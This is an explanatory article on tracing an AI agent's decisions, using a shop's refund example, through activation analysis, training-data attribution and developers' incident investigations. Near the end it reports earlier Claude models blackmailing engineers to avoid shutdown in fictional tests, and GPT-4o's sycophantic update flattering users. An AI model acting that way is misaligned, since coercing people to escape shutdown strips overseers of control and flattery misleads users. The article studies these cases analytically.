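When the intervention was applied to correct decisions, more than half became wrong. If it had removed only the cause of the errors, those decisions should have stayed correct. It seems to push the model away from one option whether or not that option is a mistake.

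Comparing the chosen direction with random ones shows whether its effect is specific. On Phi-3.5-mini, the chosen direction gained 55 decisions and a random push gained only 14, so the chosen direction had a specific effect. On Mistral-7B, the chosen direction gained 12, fewer than the average of 29 for random directions. An experimenter who tested only the chosen direction on Mistral-7B would have reported a small success and perhaps claimed to have found the mechanism.

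Li and Li then settled their methods before running a final test on three models. Only the result on Qwen3-8B met all their conditions for being called a repair. The intervention broke none of that model's 211 correct decisions, but it acted on only six of them, so the test gives little evidence of how it affects the correct decisions it acts on. Adjusting the output scores of the four options, without changing the activations, gained 35 decisions on this model, compared with 38 for the intervention. Successfully changing a model's behaviour doesn't by itself show that an explanation of its internals is correct.

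### Different texts, the same position

Suppose the shop had a model with public weights, and researchers found a direction in its activations that controls whether it pays a refund or looks up the order first. They could measure the activations along that direction before Wednesday's refund, find them far towards "pay", and show that moving them back produces a lookup. This would partly explain the decision, but the shop wants to know which sentence, setting or training choice produced that state. The measurement wouldn't show this, because many different contexts could have produced the same state.

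Different inputs probably do not lead to exactly the same hidden state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues in its title that different prompts produce different states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that this holds for language models under certain conditions, which GPT-2 meets. Where this holds, someone with the complete hidden states could in principle work out exactly what the model had read, although doing so efficiently is difficult.

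This refutes the literal claim but doesn't help the shop much. A good execution log already contains the text the model received. The shop wants to know which part of that text mattered, and a method that recovers all of it doesn't show that.

The argument also holds for states that are far from identical. The tool-call vector is a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so two states can differ in almost every other direction and still have the same position along it. If the decision depends mostly on that position, both contexts lead to the same decision, and the position alone doesn't show whether they did so for different reasons.

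In an invented example, the model usually pays when its position exceeds 50.

| Context | Position |
|---|---|
| A: summary omits the delivery status, old description of `issue_refund` | 62 |
| B: as A, with the delivery status restored | 35 |
| C: as A, with the new description | 44 |
| D: delivery status present, old description, and a prompt that discourages lookups | 62 |

A and D have the same position, 62, so the shop can't tell from that number whether to repair the summary or the prompt. Comparing A with B and C helps, because it shows that either edit would bring the position below 50 and that restoring the delivery status has the larger effect. But this is the same kind of experiment as before, measuring a position instead of a refund rate, and the explanation comes from changing the text.

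Measuring the position takes a single pass through the model, whereas measuring a refund rate may take hundreds of runs. It can also reveal an influence too weak to change the outcome, such as an edit that moves the position from 90 to 70. In simple cases, the shop could get much the same information from the score the model gives the first token of each tool's name, which also takes one pass. The activations are more useful when the shop wants to know whether two contexts lead to a refund in the same way.

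The evidence for shared positions is strong but partly indirect. Gong and colleagues could block calls in coding, email and database tasks with a single direction, which suggests that different requests depend on it. They warn that requests may share a state without reaching it in the same way; an explicit instruction and an indirect question might get there through different computations. Their component table records the probability of a call, not the position along the direction, so it doesn't show whether changing the template and changing the verb affect the same state.

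### Following features back to the text

Features can narrow the search because each one responds to recognisable text. Gong and colleagues used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to break the output of each feed-forward block into features. They looked at layers 20 to 23, where the difference between the requests builds up along the vector. Feed-forward blocks contributed 77.7% of that build-up, and attention the rest.

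In Qwen3-8B, the prompt already favours a call, and the verb affects the decision mostly because analysis verbs activate features that push against calling. These features contributed about twice as much to the difference between analysis and action requests as the features that were more active on action requests. One of them was most active on requests to "discuss" or "explore", and its direction pointed towards words such as "none" and "nothing".

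The researchers tested this account by deleting the output of five suppressing features out of 655,360. Calls on analysis requests rose from 3.0% to 25.5%, while deleting five comparable features chosen at random had no such effect. The position along the vector shows only that something is holding back a call, whereas the features also suggest which words in the request are responsible. The deletion confirms that these features help suppress the call.

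The same method could help the shop. Suppose a feature that responds to finished work is active on the words "order details retrieved" in Tuesday's summary, and deleting the feature's output makes the model look up the order. The shop would then know which sentence to test and have some idea of how it led to the refund. It should still rewrite the sentence and rerun the pipeline, because the feature might be responding to other parts of the context too.

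This chain becomes harder to follow the more of it one tries to trace. The five features accounted for less than 9% of the distance along the vector between the two kinds of request. Gong and colleagues examined the 640 features that seemed most important, but could not label 214 of them with their rules. The labels summarize examples, so a feature that mostly responds to "discuss" may also respond to text nobody has looked at.

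They also searched for a small set of components that would account for the decision. Copying the outputs of 18 selected components from an action run into an analysis run recovered all of the difference in score. But random sets of 18 components recovered about 98%, so this result doesn't show that the selected components play a special role in the decision.

A stricter test kept only the most important connections between components and cut the rest. With 2,000 connections, the network included all 18 components but recovered none of the difference between the requests. With 100,000 connections among 1,075 components, it recovered 81%. A person can't read an explanation with 100,000 connections the way they can read a rule in code, and even this explanation is incomplete. Gong and colleagues say they haven't yet worked out in detail how the prompt and the request produce the vector.

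All of this concerns one yes-or-no choice at the first token, with reasoning switched off. If the model writes several paragraphs before it requests a refund, the decision may form gradually over hundreds of tokens. An investigator would have to repeat the analysis at many of those tokens or guess which ones matter.

Editing the text avoids part of this difficulty. If restoring the delivery status prevents the refund, the experiment measures the total effect of that change, however many components transmit it. But if the shop restores the status, rewrites the description and removes the line about lookups, and the model still pays first, the activations can show which features are active before the payment but not what in the model's training gave those features their influence.

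## Tracing a decision to how the model was trained

If the shop traces a refund to a sentence in a prompt, it can find out who wrote the sentence and change it. But nobody directly writes a habit in the model's weights. Developers shape it by choosing the training data, the objective and often a written set of rules for the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model in ChatGPT. It starts with a pre-trained model and trains it to imitate ideal responses written by people or other models, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model's own responses according to several signals. If $r_k(a)$ is the rating that signal $k$ gives to response $a$, and $\lambda_k$ is the importance of that signal, a simple total is

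$$R(a) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, r_k(a).$$

Suppose a developer rates two ways of handling a complaint, with these invented values:

| Response | Accuracy rating | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order first | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Refunds at once | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If accuracy has a weight of 1 and the customer rating a weight of 0.2, the lookup scores 0.98 and the immediate refund 0.70. If the developer raises the rating's weight to 1, perhaps to make the model friendlier, the immediate refund scores 1.5 and the lookup 1.3. The developer has then trained the model to refund first, although neither signal is specifically about refunds.

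### The influence of one training example

Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's output. The direct method is to remove an example, train the model again and compare the results, but this takes one training run per example. An influence function estimates the difference without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it as

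$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*, z')^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*, z).$$

- $z$ is a training example, and $z'$ is the output to explain, such as the refund call in Wednesday's context.
- $\theta^*$ stands for the weights after training. The loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta^*, z')$ is low when the model finds $z'$ probable.
- The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ has one number for each weight, which gives the change in the loss if that weight rises slightly.
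- $H$, the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Its inverse $H^{-1}$ converts the pull of one example into the distance the weights would move, given that the other examples hold them in place.

A positive score means that the model would assign $z'$ a lower probability if it had not trained on $z$. Suppose a model has a single weight, the two gradients are −2 and −3, and $H$ is 6. The score is $(-2)(-3)/6 = 1$, so with 1,000 training examples, removing $z$ would raise the loss on $z'$ by about 0.001. If $H$ were 12, the other data would constrain the weight more strongly, and the effect would be half as large.

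Large models need approximations because the Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries for 7 billion weights. The simplest approximation leaves out the Hessian and compares the gradients directly. K-FAC and its relative EK-FAC replace the Hessian with much smaller tables for each layer, and TrackStar also compresses the gradients. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. The effect of removing one example can also vary by chance between training runs.

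### Accuracy and cost

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared several methods' predictions with the results of retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times to see how changes in the data affected its results on 50 test passages. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

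| Method | What it needs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few saved stages of the run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final weights | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final weights, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, obtain this accuracy by calculating the influence exactly, working backwards through every training step. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), such a calculation takes about as much computation as training itself. This is practical for a small fine-tuning run, but for a frontier model it would mean using as much computation as the original training to explain one output or one group of outputs.

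Methods that need less computation now run on very large models. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied three of them to a model with 110 billion parameters on four H200 processors. That test measured only speed and memory, on 512 training sequences. The paper tested accuracy on models with up to 7 billion parameters. On GPT-2, its best method reached a correlation of 0.845 with the effects of removing single sequences, and it was faster than MAGIC. That correlation isn't directly comparable with those in the table, which come from a different test.

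### Influential text and matching text

A developer could also search the training data for passages that resemble the model's output. This takes much less computation, but it doesn't measure how those passages affected the weights. A passage about refunds for missing parcels might be one of thousands and have made no difference. The habit of paying first might instead come from conversations about hotel bookings in which quick agreement earned high ratings.

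To compare the two methods, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then took the cases that only the model trained on the full data got right, and checked whether each method ranked the removed sentences among its top ten.

For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the influence methods' top ten results contained the pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the influence methods reached at most 30%, while BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 100%. Keyword search is probably unusually easy for reflexives because the correct and incorrect versions of a sentence differ only in a word such as "himself". BM25 matched the best influence method on one other pattern and did worse on the rest.

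Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest mentioned only one part. Some of these may be real influences, since a model that has often read "Paris" is more likely to guess it. Removing the supporting sentences lowered that model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so either most of its correct answers didn't depend on them or the filter missed some. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model once and estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 730 hours of GPU time.

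### Removing the suspected examples

Rosser and Lee tested whether attributing a behaviour to training documents helps to remove it. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 25,000 documents. They chose seven behaviours, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the documents by their apparent contribution, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. The ranking methods included EK-FAC, a probe on the model's activations, and another language model that read every document.

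For all the behaviours except refusal of harmful requests, removing the top-ranked documents worked no better than removing random ones. Removing the top 10% didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less, even though only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings". Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce bold type either.

The methods did work when Rosser and Lee had put the cause in the training data themselves. They trained a model on 6,000 documents of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then tried several ways of removing half of the documents.

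| How they chose the half to remove | Risky documents removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each document | 97% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC used the most compute, about two hours on eight H200 processors, and did little better than chance. The task was easier for the language model than most investigations would be, because the risky documents were easy to recognize.

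Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven behaviours were already present before fine-tuning, as part of an assistant-like character that almost any fine-tuning brings out. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of them, which supports this explanation. They used a small sample of the data and trained only a small set of added weights, so full training might behave differently. If they are right, a developer could search the fine-tuning data for the origin of "pay first" without finding any examples to remove.

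Other habits do seem to depend on a small part of the data. *Concept Influence*, a 2026 study that measures how training data influences a general trait instead of a single output, used a dataset of insecure code. Models trained on the whole dataset had an "evil" score of about 1%, while models trained on the subset ranked most influential scored about 10%. This shows that the subset is enough to produce the trait, but not that removing the subset would prevent it.

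### Two faults in Grok's instructions

Developers' own investigations show how much easier it is to trace a fault in text or code. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to IT-Online, xAI found that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* quotes the company as dating the change to about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. xAI didn't name the person responsible.

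In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a change to code that feeds into Grok brought back outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the company blamed these instructions, not the language model, because they led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones.

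Rerunning Grok on the same posts with and without the old instructions would test this explanation. Grok's weights may have contributed too, because another model might have refused to mirror an extremist post even with the same instruction.

Outsiders could check only part of this. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the May incident, but its internal record of who changed what is not public. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI hadn't clarified whether the same change explained Grok's doubts about the Holocaust death toll. Members of Congress asked xAI what safeguards it had added since May, and whether tests before an update on 4 July had shown any sign of antisemitism (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). If the faulty code arrived on 7 July, as xAI says, those tests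 could not have included it.

### Faults in training

OpenAI's explanation of a fault in GPT-4o is much less definite. An update of 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI gave a fuller explanation that involved several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

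Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, so the changes may have interacted, as the shop's two edits did. But OpenAI calls its account an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part". It does not report retraining the model with one of the changes left out. Outsiders could see that the model had become more flattering, but they had no access to the reward signals or their relative importance.

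The repair also shows how changing a prompt differs from changing weights. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, which quickly reduced the problem. It also went back to an earlier version of the model instead of correcting the weights, and this rollback took about 24 hours.

A stranger case from 2026 has better evidence. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports how the company investigated:

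1. It found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.
2. It compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs that contained them.
3. It tracked the habit during training. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, which suggests that the habit had spread.
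4. It searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Reusing a model's outputs as training data can pass on such a habit.

OpenAI traced the habit to one reward signal, which is an unusually specific cause for a learned behaviour. The investigation was easier because a program can count the word "goblin" in every output, whereas identifying sycophancy requires judgement. However, OpenAI doesn't report the decisive comparison, with a model trained in the same way but without that reward. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex telling the model not to mention goblins and other creatures unless they were relevant. Users can read and remove that instruction, but they can't inspect the reward signal or the training data.

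Sometimes a developer can trace a decision only to a stage of training. In tests with fictional scenarios, earlier Claude models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considers whether later training had rewarded such behaviour by mistake or had failed to remove a tendency from pre-training. Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of the later training on a smaller model. The misaligned behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, so the company concluded that the tendency came largely from pre-training.

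Anthropic believes the behaviour has a more specific cause, internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. The experiment with the smaller model doesn't test that claim. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs, together with documents about Anthropic's rules for Claude, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, but that doesn't prove the internet text caused the behaviour.

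### Published rules as design documents

Those rules are Claude's constitution, a published description of the values and character that Anthropic wants the model to have. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Such documents are the closest thing to a readable design for the weights, and they help distinguish intended behaviour from accidents. OpenAI says the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update was a departure from the company's design.

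If, under the published rules, the shop's model should avoid unnecessary questions and act on reasonable requests, an immediate refund could result from the developer's deliberate choice. If the rules instead require the model to verify claims before spending money, the refund is more likely to be a failure of training. The rules alone can't prove either explanation, because they record what the developer wanted and the model may have learned something else. The fall from 65% to 19% also shows that training on such documents can change behaviour considerably without guaranteeing that the model will follow them.

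### What the shop can do with a model it rents

The shop can pin the model version by requesting a dated release instead of a general name that the provider may redirect to a newer model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies the withdrawn GPT-4o update as `gpt-4o-2025-04-25` and the version that replaced it as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. Pinning gives the shop time to test an update before customers use it, but only until the provider withdraws the old version.

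The shop should rerun its saved contexts whenever the version changes, and also at regular intervals, because some updates aren't clearly announced. OpenAI didn't actively announce the GPT-4o update, for example, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Suppose the shop runs 40 saved complaints 20 times each on the old and new versions, with the same prompts and tools, and unchecked refunds rise from 5% to 12%. The margin of error on that difference is about 3 points, so the update almost certainly changed how the model handles these complaints.

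The test has to measure the decision itself. OpenAI's tests before launch looked good partly because none of them measured sycophancy, and the users who tried the update liked it.

If the shop fine-tunes a model, it can investigate that stage much further, because it has the data and can save the whole training run. Quirke and colleagues point out that open models such as Llama and Qwen come with only their final weights, so users can apply methods like MAGIC only to their own fine-tuning. These methods can't trace behavior that the model learned in its original training.

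The shop can't calculate influence for a rented model because it has neither the weights nor the training data. Developers usually describe the data in very general terms. Willison (2025), in *System Card*, quotes Anthropic's description for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which begins with "a proprietary mix of publicly available information on the Internet".

Quirke and colleagues describe a method in which a developer generates many responses to one prompt, scores how strongly each shows the unwanted behaviour, and estimates which training examples contributed to it. The provider could do this with Wednesday's complaint, retrain the model without the suspected examples, and count the refunds again. If the behaviour came from pre-training, the provider would have to repeat that stage, which is the most expensive part of training, and the new model could still differ by chance from the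 one that refunded the coffee machine.
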